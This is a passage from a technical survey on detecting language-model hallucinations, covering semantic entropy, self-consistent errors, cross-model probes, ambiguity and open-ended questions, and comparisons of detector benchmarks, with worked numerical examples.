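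The witnesses must also be at least partly independent. If two of them only repeat what the first one told them, the probability stays at 0.30. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann include both conditions when they describe coherence as a property that raises confidence in reports from "independent and partially reliable sources".

Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Olsson points out that two witnesses who both name Steve agree more strikingly than two who both name "Steve, Martin or David". In the formula, a witness who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 13.5 when there are ten suspects but by only 1.5 when there are two. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is therefore weak evidence, even from independent witnesses.

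A detective story by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield seems to show that coherence is no guide to truth. A detective has good evidence that Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story now fits together better, but it is less likely to be true as a whole because it contains one more claim that could be false. Olsson replies that the interesting question concerns claims someone actually believes, not claims considered in the abstract. Agreement among witnesses is evidence because of how their reports came about, since independent witnesses would rarely make the same mistake.

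A coherence score is computed from the content of the answers, which does not reveal how they were produced. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, argue that coherence cannot be separated from the other factors that determine how much to believe a set of reports, such as the reliability of the sources. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, disputes the conditions their proof holds fixed. But even a perfect measure of coherence would not show whether the sources were independent, and ten answers from one language model all come from the same training.

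### How much repeated answers from one system can prove

A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect of shared training. For each question, a system is in one of three states. With probability 0.6, it knows the answer and always gives it. With probability 0.1, it has learned a particular wrong answer and always gives that. With probability 0.3, it has learned nothing useful and guesses at random among five equally likely options, one of which is right.

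A single answer is right with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. If *n* answers all agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.6 + 0.3/5ⁿ) / (0.7 + 1.5/5ⁿ)

The numerator is the probability that all *n* answers are right, and the denominator is the probability that they all agree. The last column of the table gives the result for *n* independent witnesses who are also right 66% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other four options.

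| Answers, all the same | Chance that one system's answers agree | Chance they are right | Chance right for independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.805 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.857 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.857 | over 0.999 |

The first few samples help by exposing guesses. After that, almost all the questions with unanimous answers are ones the system always answers correctly or ones to which it always gives the same wrong answer, in a ratio of six to one. More samples cannot separate these two groups, so the probability that a unanimous answer is correct never exceeds 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857.

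For real models the ceiling can be much lower. In the Semantic Energy tests described earlier, as few as 56% of unanimous answers were right.

In the same invented system, semantic entropy should distinguish wrong guesses from right answers with an AUROC of 0.95, but fixed errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.45. These figures assume many samples per question and treat all guessed questions as equally uncertain. The second figure is below chance because every fixed error has an entropy of zero, while a few right answers are lucky guesses whose samples disagree, which makes them look riskier than the fixed errors.

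The AUROC for all wrong answers is 0.81, even though 29% of them stay the same in every sample. This method can therefore have an overall AUROC of about 0.8, like the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported, and still be unable to detect a substantial minority of errors.

### How well detectors find self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted real models' errors into self-consistent and inconsistent ones. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and used an NLI model to compare meanings. The error counted as self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer, and as inconsistent if any differed.

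This rule puts some very stable errors in the inconsistent group, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time still has a 54% chance of giving at least one different answer in 15. The low temperature has the opposite effect. Some errors in the self-consistent group would vary at temperature 1, the setting that Farquhar and colleagues used. For example, if a model choosing between two one-token answers gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, that probability rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5, and the chance that all 15 samples are wrong rises from 4% to 40%.

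To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The table averages their AUROC figures over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
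|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), the model judging its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The averages are close to what the invented system predicts. Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods on inconsistent errors, so a developer who tested it mainly on those would be badly misled about how well it detects errors.

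The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, but they stayed above chance on average. Results from the probes, which read the model's hidden states, suggest that a repeated error differs somewhat from a known fact inside the network, even when the output does not show it. The difference is harder to detect than for inconsistent errors, especially in subjects the probe was not trained on.

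Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A detector can therefore get worse as a model gets better. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 10 of each. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on the first kind and 0.45 on the second, its overall AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.68, even though the larger model makes half as many errors. These counts are invented, and Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the trend may not continue in current ones. But the trend is what we would expect if larger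 models mostly replace guesses with knowledge and keep their learned mistakes.

### Using a second model's hidden states

A repeated error is easier to detect with a model that does not share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap is probably low partly because the Llama model is five times as large and knows more. The figure comes from one pair of models and may not hold for popular misconceptions, which are common in every model's training data.

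Their cross-model probe uses this difference between models:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe on its hidden states produces a risk score, *s*₁.
2. A program gives the question and the finished answer to a second model, called the verifier, and stores the verifier's hidden state. The verifier does not write anything.
3. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's hidden states, produces another risk score, *s*₂.
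4. The final score is (1 − λ)*s*₁ + λ*s*₂, where the developers choose λ between 0 and 1 by testing values on a separate set of questions.

Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same question set and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other. The AUROC rose in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10. Inconsistent errors also became somewhat easier to detect.

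The gain could come from the verifier's greater knowledge or from the different mistakes it makes. A test with Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ helps separate these explanations. The model's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
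| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The small verifiers did worse than the model's own probe when used alone, but combining the two beat either one. The verifiers' superior knowledge can't explain that, so the two models must have contributed partly different evidence. With the large verifiers, nearly all the benefit came from the verifier. For Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting gave zero weight to the first model's hidden states.

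Tan and colleagues conclude that a large verifier from a different family works best. Size clearly mattered more than family in this test. Changing the family added only about 0.01 at either size, a small difference for one model and one question set. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier could also ask it the question directly. The probe's advantage is speed, because the verifier reads an answer only once, while methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers.

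The verifier's probe needs only the text of the first model's answer, so a developer could use an open model to check a commercial one whose hidden states are unavailable. Someone would still have to collect answers from the commercial model and mark them right or wrong to train the probe.

### Preference training and uniform answers

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training makes answers that people liked more probable than those they rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, adjusts the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

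If preference training concentrates probability on one acceptable answer, a model might repeat that answer even when it has learned little about the subject. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested this by drawing ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1 and counting the questions for which all ten fell into one cluster.

| Final model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model's share |
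|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, built on Mistral | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The average number of clusters per question for Qwen3-14B fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Two other chatbots, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, had single-cluster shares of 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO, which fits the small rise in Zephyr. The effect is large in Qwen, but no model from the intermediate stage is available, so it is unclear which stage caused the loss. Preference training evidently does not always reduce variety, since Tulu 3 also went through it and remained about as varied as its base model.

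These percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting two answers as the same. Liu's main method compares wording instead of meaning. It lists the pairs of neighboring characters in each answer, then divides the number of pairs the answers share by the number of distinct pairs across both. It puts the answers in the same cluster if the result is at least 0.4.

By this measure, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" have a similarity above 0.9 and count as the same answer. The first sentence and "It is G12C" have a similarity below 0.2 and count as different answers. Part of the rise from 1.0% to 28.5% could therefore be because the chatbot words its answers more uniformly than the base model does.

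Other clustering methods give very different results:

- On the same 200 questions, three NLI models found a single cluster for only 6% to 9% of Qwen3-14B's answers, not 28.5%.
- On 790 questions, the character method found a single cluster for 40%, while sentence embeddings found one for 79%.
- For Mistral 7B, the character method gave 1.0%, but embeddings gave 33.5%, even with a longer limit on the answers.

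Liu calls the character method the most conservative, but the NLI models found far fewer single clusters. The embedding figures look too high. For questions with a single embedding cluster, only 19% of the answer pairs entailed each other in both directions according to an NLI model. Liu suggests that the answers shared their main point but differed in detail. This is plausible, since strict entailment would separate such answers.

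Two embedding models gave a single cluster of answers for 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.03. Liu treats the comparison as independent confirmation that answers are uniform. However, the models agree on the overall pattern and hardly at all on which questions produce more clusters, so at least one of them is probably not measuring the intended property.

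The single-cluster share also depends on answer length. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens in the main experiment, which often leaves room for little more than the opening. With the character method on 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster share was 32% at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Longer answers can be worded in more ways, so this drop does not necessarily mean that their meaning became more varied.

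The experiment supports the claim that training can make one model much more uniform than another, but it doesn't establish how often the meaning becomes uniform. A single cluster also doesn't imply an error, because consistently correct answers should form one too. Liu recommends distrusting sampling methods when more than 5% of questions have a single cluster. That threshold makes little sense without a fixed clustering method, and a model that was nearly always right would exceed it. Measuring how often single-cluster answers are wrong would be more informative, but this requires some questions with known answers.

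### Errors that lead to further errors

In a long answer, one invented claim can make others more likely. Chakrabarti measured this by having Claude check the claims in long answers against the web. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 8B made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one, or 1.71 times as often. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 74% and 80%, or 1.08 times as often.

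Larger models thus started fewer chains of errors but were relatively more likely to continue them. The subject matter may explain part of this pattern, because claims about an obscure part of someone's life tend to appear together and are all hard to get right. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers controls for the difficulty of the whole topic but not of its parts.

Detectors seem to react less to the later errors in a chain. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for these errors than for the first fabrication. The false text before a claim can't directly cause this difference, because Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 answers written from the original prompt alone.

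The scoring rule may explain this. An NLI model labelled each of the 25 answers as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score was the entropy of the labels. Suppose an answer contains the invented claims that Edith Marlowe designed the Alder Bridge and that she won a medal for it. Other answers may contradict the first claim by naming Thomas Reeve, but hardly any will mention a medal, so nearly all of them will be labelled neutral for the medal claim.

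If 24 answers are neutral and one supports the claim, the entropy is 0.168, almost exactly the average that Chakrabarti found for later fabrications by the 8B model. The entropy would be low because the other answers do not mention the claim, not because they agree with it. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT counts a missing detail as a lack of support, so it would give the medal a risk score of 0.96. Some of the apparent failure to detect such fabrications may therefore come from how the entropy measure treats answers that omit a claim. A developer can change this, but doing so causes more false alarms.

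Chakrabarti explains the chains by comparing the model with a stronger one, called the oracle. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a possible next token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the oracle's, their disagreement is

δ(*x*) = ln *p*(*x*) − ln *q*(*x*)

The average of δ over the model's own choices measures how far the two models differ overall, and the variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly they differ from token to token. Both rise at the first false claim in an answer, as does the entropy of the model's token probabilities. The entropy then falls halfway back to normal in less than one token, while the disagreement with the oracle takes roughly three to five. A detector based on token probabilities should therefore have its clearest signal just as the first fabrication begins.

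Chakrabarti infers that the model's own outputs cannot reveal this risk, because the formula includes the oracle's probabilities. The formula alone does not justify that conclusion. An answer's truth also depends on something outside the model, yet semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's outputs, predicts it fairly well when the model is guessing. Experiments are needed to determine whether outputs can also predict this risk.

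As a test of whether the risk causes later errors, a program changed the model's token probabilities while it generated an answer. Wherever the oracle gave a high probability to a token that the model underrated, the program reduced the variance of the disagreement and kept its average the same. In six models, this lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti describes these reductions as an upper limit, because the method needs a larger model running alongside and the figures come from the best of several settings, chosen afterwards.

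A narrower test changed only the text between one false claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This is weak evidence because the original answers were chosen for having two false claims in a row, so some of the second claims would have come out right on any new attempt. For the 8B model, the change prevented 33% to 39% of the second errors, but only half of the claims that followed a false one were false in the first place.

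### Which remedies add new evidence

We can roughly compare remedies using the invented system from the start of this section. When all its samples agree, the odds are six to one that they are right. Further evidence multiplies these odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the answer is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is the system's fixed wrong one. The probabilities in this table are also invented.

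| Further evidence that supports the answer | Factor | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more samples from the same system | 1.0 | 0.857 |
| One answer from a similar system with unrelated errors | 7.8 | 0.979 |
| One answer from a similar system that repeats the error half the time | 1.3 | 0.888 |
| A document that supports right answers 90% of the time and this error 5% of the time | 18 | 0.991 |
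| A document that supports right answers 90% of the time and this error 50% of the time | 1.8 | 0.915 |

One answer from an unrelated system is more useful than any number of further samples from the first system. Most of this benefit disappears if the two systems make the same mistakes, however accurate each one is. SAC3 also gets answers from a second model, and its mixed results fit this reasoning. A later section looks at how similar the creative output of different models has become.

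Retrieval also needs independent sources. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors. If a model learned a mistake from popular web pages, a search may return the same pages and appear to confirm it. A drug label or a county archive is better evidence than another popular summary because its authors learned the facts independently.

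Philosophers raise a similar problem for theories that justify beliefs by coherence alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the isolation objection, which holds that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and have no contact with reality. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Retrieval gives a model's answers that kind of outside support, provided that the documents do not repeat the same mistake.

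Token probabilities come from the same network as the answers, so they are not independent evidence and add only a little to what the samples show. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will give it a high probability. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.56 on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. Liu got 0.60 with token entropy on questions whose answers formed a single cluster, and Semantic Energy scored about the same or slightly higher when all answers agreed.

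Asking the model whether its answer is true gives conflicting results. P(True) averaged 0.66 on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, but Liu found an AUROC of 0.43 on TruthfulQA. In Liu's test, the model judged 90% of its answers to be true, but only 42% were. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, since a model that has learned a misconception that TruthfulQA tests is likely to judge it true when asked again.

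Rewording the question can expose more of these errors than adding samples, but fewer than adding evidence. The paraphrases go to the same model, so they cannot correct an error it makes under every wording. But some errors are fixed only for a particular wording, like ChatGPT's answer about the prime number 3691. If rewording the question changed half of the invented system's fixed errors, the ceiling would rise from 0.857 to 0.6/0.65, or 0.923.

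Raising the temperature has a more limited effect, because it only makes alternatives that already had some probability appear more often. In Liu's test with five samples on 50 questions, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-cluster share from 62% to 38%. At high temperatures, right answers also start to vary, so disagreement becomes a weaker sign of error.

A developer can save money by sampling a few answers to each question and consulting a document or a second model only when they disagree. For the invented system, this sends 30% of the questions for further checking and catches the wrong guesses, but it misses every fixed error. Catching those requires spending part of the budget on checking unanimous answers. If there are enough marked answers to train it, a cross-model probe is a cheap way to choose which unanimous answers to check.

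## Questions with several acceptable answers

Disagreement among a model's answers can also mislead when all of them are right. If a user asks for a prime number below 10, there are four correct answers (2, 3, 5 and 7), and a model that gives each equally often has a semantic entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The earlier sotorasib sample, with clusters of six, three and one, scored only 0.898, although four of its ten answers were wrong. Any threshold low enough to flag the sotorasib answer will therefore also flag the prime number.

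The score would also be 1.386 if the model named 2, 3, 5 and 9 equally often, even though 9 is not a prime. For a request like this, the entropy reflects how many different replies the model gives but provides almost no information about whether they are correct.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a request to name a prime below 10 will still have four correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

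Semantic entropy in fact adds them together. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. Suppose that half of a model's answers are about teams, and all of these name the New York Yankees. The other half are about players and split evenly between Yogi Berra, who is correct, and Joe DiMaggio. The three shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.040. If we know which reading each answer is based on, we can split this into two parts:

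total entropy = disagreement between readings + average entropy within a reading

1.040 = 0.693 + 0.347

The first part is aleatoric because it comes only from the question having two readings. The second part is epistemic. It is the average of the entropy of the team answers (0) and that of the player answers (0.693). Plain semantic entropy gives only the total.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can recover the epistemic part from the spread of the answers alone. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the model's probabilities *p* and the true distribution of answers *p**:

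distance = Σᵢ *p**ᵢ ln(*p**ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

If the four primes are equally good replies and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the distance is 0. If the model gives 0.25 to each of four answers to a question with one right answer, the distance is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same.

When a question has only one right answer, a wide spread in a model's answers shows that many of them are wrong. A model that divides its answers evenly among four options, for example, is wrong at least 75% of the time. This explains why consistency scores do well on trivia. A narrow spread is evidence of a correct answer only for models that are usually right, because a model can also give the same wrong answer consistently.

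### Where harmless variation comes from

Many questions are ambiguous. AmbigQA is a widely used test set based on real Google searches. Its creators found more than one plausible answer for over half of the searches they examined, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). For example, AmbigQA accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as answers to "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" A model that alternates between these two answers may have learned both facts.

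Answers can also differ in their level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Those three answers alone have an entropy of 0.64. Naive entropy, which ignores meaning, did not flag one. The looser matching rule from the biography test would merge the two clusters, but it can also merge dates that contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that clustering requires judging the context, since the exact day matters for some questions and probably not for this one.

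A third source is emphasis. For example, a model rewriting part of a biography may bring up different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues describe such a model as uncertain about the order of the facts, "not about the facts themselves".

Open-ended requests are a separate problem because they can be clear and still have many good answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. A user can clarify an ambiguous question, but clarifying "name a prime below 10" would not reduce the number of correct answers.

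*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a chatbot search for information or decline to answer when knowledge is missing, ask the user what they mean when the question is ambiguous, and offer several answers when several are valid. A single uncertainty score is not enough to choose among these responses.

### Tests on questions with more than one answer

To test existing scores, Tomov and colleagues used how often English Wikipedia mentions a fact to estimate how often the corresponding correct answer should appear. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 29%. They did this for 2,553 questions from AmbigQA and 468 from MAQA, a set of questions with several answers.

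The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by how far the model was from the true shares. As with AUROC, random ranking would score 0.5. The figures are averages over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
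| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on the last two sets as close to random, but a model's answers can be far from the Wikipedia shares without being wrong. Suppose one model answers the fire triangle question with "heat" 98% of the time and with fuel or oxygen 1% of the time each. It is never wrong, but its distance is 1.91. A second model gives heat, fuel and water 33% each and oxygen 1%. It is wrong a third of the time, yet its distance is 1.03. The test therefore shows that these scores cannot measure how well a model reproduces a distribution, but most users care more about whether the answer they receive is true.

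Goloburda and colleagues measured wrong answers directly. They had GPT-5 write three versions of questions from MAQA, which people then checked and corrected. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out a necessary detail, for example by replacing the names of three football tournaments with "all three of those tournaments". This produced 539 sets of three questions.

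Each method's score is its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the method improves accuracy when a program discards the riskiest answers first. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. The table averages the results for three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
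|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average similarity of the answers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy ranked errors nearly as well among questions with several right answers as among questions with one. Missing knowledge apparently adds to the spread of answers beyond the variety that the question allows. This is much less discouraging than the result from Tomov and colleagues, but the problem with the prime number remains. The second column compares open-ended questions only with each other, while a chatbot receives both kinds and would have to apply one threshold to all of them.

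The last column needs careful interpretation because a response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models asked for clarification in 0% to 3.5% of cases, so nearly every answer to an ambiguous question counted as an error. A score therefore did well if it was high on those questions. AmbigQA accepts an answer that fits any listed reading, so disagreement caused by ambiguity is a false alarm there but a successful detection in the last column. The prompt may have contributed to the low rate of clarification, since it told the models to provide only the answer in one sentence, with no extra text.

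In practice, ambiguity often produces little disagreement between answers. Goloburda and colleagues found that models mostly choose one reading and answer confidently. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' data, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. If these results are typical, ambiguous questions cause fewer false alarms than expected, but a low score may hide a misunderstanding, as when someone who wanted to know about players gets a consistent answer about the Yankees.

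### Prompting again with an earlier answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, a 2024 paper by Yadkori and colleagues, proposes a way to isolate the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues describe it, a program prompts the model repeatedly, adds earlier answers to the prompt, and measures how much they influence later ones. The assumption is that if a model has the relevant knowledge, an answer in the prompt will not sway it, even when it has several good answers.

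The measure is mutual information, which compares how often two answers occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

mutual information = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln(*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)))

Suppose a model guesses between G12C and G12D with equal probability, then repeats whichever answer it is shown. The mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693. If a model picks one of the four primes at random and ignores the prime in the prompt, the mutual information is 0, as intended. But a model asked twice for a prime might reasonably avoid repeating itself. If it always picks at random from the other three, the mutual information is ln(4/3), or 0.288, even though every answer is correct.

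Independent tests have not supported the method. Tomov and colleagues got averages of 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.61 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on MAQA, almost the same as for semantic entropy. They argue that the method's assumption is unrealistic, citing research on how models handle a prompt that conflicts with what they have learned. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B and got a PRR of 0.01 on AmbigQA, against 0.42 for semantic entropy, and 0.20 on TriviaQA, against 0.64. The method worked well on TriviaQA in the first study, so the two implementations probably differ in some important way.

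### Clarifying the question first

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two parts by resolving the ambiguity before the model answers:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be that "this country" refers to the US.
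2. The model being tested answers each clarified version several times.
3. A program computes the entropy of the answers to each version, and the average is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
4. It pools the answers to all the versions and computes their entropy. The amount by which this exceeds the average is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

This is the calculation from the World Series example, with a language model supplying the readings. Walha and colleagues keep the procedure but replace the clusters with graded similarities between sentence embeddings, using the same kind of entropy as kernel language entropy. They report that this detects ambiguity and predicts errors better than earlier methods. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) looks for the unclear part of a question, which would let a chatbot ask about that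 part alone. AmbigQA can't test this directly, because it lists a question's readings but doesn't mark the ambiguous words.

Clarification multiplies the amount of sampling, since five versions with ten answers each require 50 answers. It also depends on the clarifying model finding the right readings. If the model overlooks the one about players, the remaining disagreement looks like missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the epistemic estimate assumes ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and open-ended requests violate that assumption. "Name a prime below 10" needs no clarification, so the method would count all 1.386 nats as ignorance.

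### Predicting ambiguity with a classifier

Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, and use that estimate to adjust the error prediction. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

The gain may not come from recognizing ambiguity. The classifier had an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet its estimates helped more than the dataset's own ambiguity labels, which raised the PRR only to 0.47 and 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the estimates may reflect other evidence about errors, since the classifier's inputs include more than the score it adjusts.

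One of their examples also suggests this. The number of levels in Pac-Man is either 256 or 21, depending on whether one counts the levels after the difficulty stops rising. The adjustment lowered the predicted chance of error on this question from 73.8% to 0.0%. But the classifier gave it a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous, only slightly higher than the 0.44 it gave to "How many lines are there in a sonnet?"

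### Changing the request

A simpler remedy for some open-ended requests is to ask for all the answers at once. "List the primes below 10" has one correct reply, so disagreement between lists again suggests an error. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, tested this with 2,042 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, sampling five responses to each and measuring how much the responses agreed. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.78 for these questions, compared with 0.79 for similar questions with a single answer.

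Listing every acceptable answer works only if the list is short enough to complete. When it isn't, a program can check each reply separately, as Farquhar and colleagues do with the claims in a biography. If a model asked for a prime number gives 9, the program can ask it several times whether 9 is prime, a question with only one correct answer. This check would still miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

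Neither approach suits a request for a story or a research idea, which has no complete list of answers and often no single fact to check. Goloburda and colleagues point out that if a request has *N* equally good replies, even an ideal model gives each a probability of only 1/*N*. A score based on the probability of the reply is then ln *N*, so it will "penalize desirable diversity". Ten story openings with ten different plots have the maximum semantic entropy for ten samples. A fact-checking program would treat that score as a warning, while someone evaluating creative writing would take it as evidence of variety. Before applying a threshold, a developer therefore has to determine whether the user asked for a fact or for one of many possible ideas.

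## Detection accuracy, thresholds and abstention

For questions with one right answer, a developer must choose a score and a threshold above which the system withholds the answer or sends it to a person. Published results are an unreliable guide to either choice. Average AUROCs for semantic entropy alone range from 0.53 to 0.79, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

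### Three comparisons of many detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering trivia, summarization, mathematics, code and tool use. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers. Every detector scored the same answers, and the methods that compare samples all used the same five per question. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions.

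The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models for five of the methods.

| Detector | All 17 datasets | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | XSum (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
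| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The probe did best, but it was trained on 60% of the labelled answers in each dataset and tested on another 20%. These results therefore cover only familiar subjects, and probes often do much worse on new ones. Perplexity needs no training and very little computation. On Llama 3.2 3B, it took 4.5 seconds per 100 answers, while semantic entropy took 444 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the extra samples.

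Low AUROCs in this benchmark are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score (whether a high value means more or less risk) after seeing the test labels. Under this rule, no AUROC can fall below 0.5. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, with about 33 left for testing. If half of those answers are wrong, an uninformative score would average about 0.58. Some of the high figures are imprecise. The model's verdict on its own answer reached 0.97 on HotpotQA for Qwen3-8B but 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B. All the HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/128, so they probably rest on only 64 or 128 pairs of answers.

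HalluScan, Cherif's comparison, is much smaller. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), giving 600 answers in total. Asking the model to rate its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.688, agreement between five samples gave 0.638, and an NLI check gave 0.584. Semantic entropy was slightly worse than chance as originally defined, and reached 0.527 after Cherif reversed its direction.

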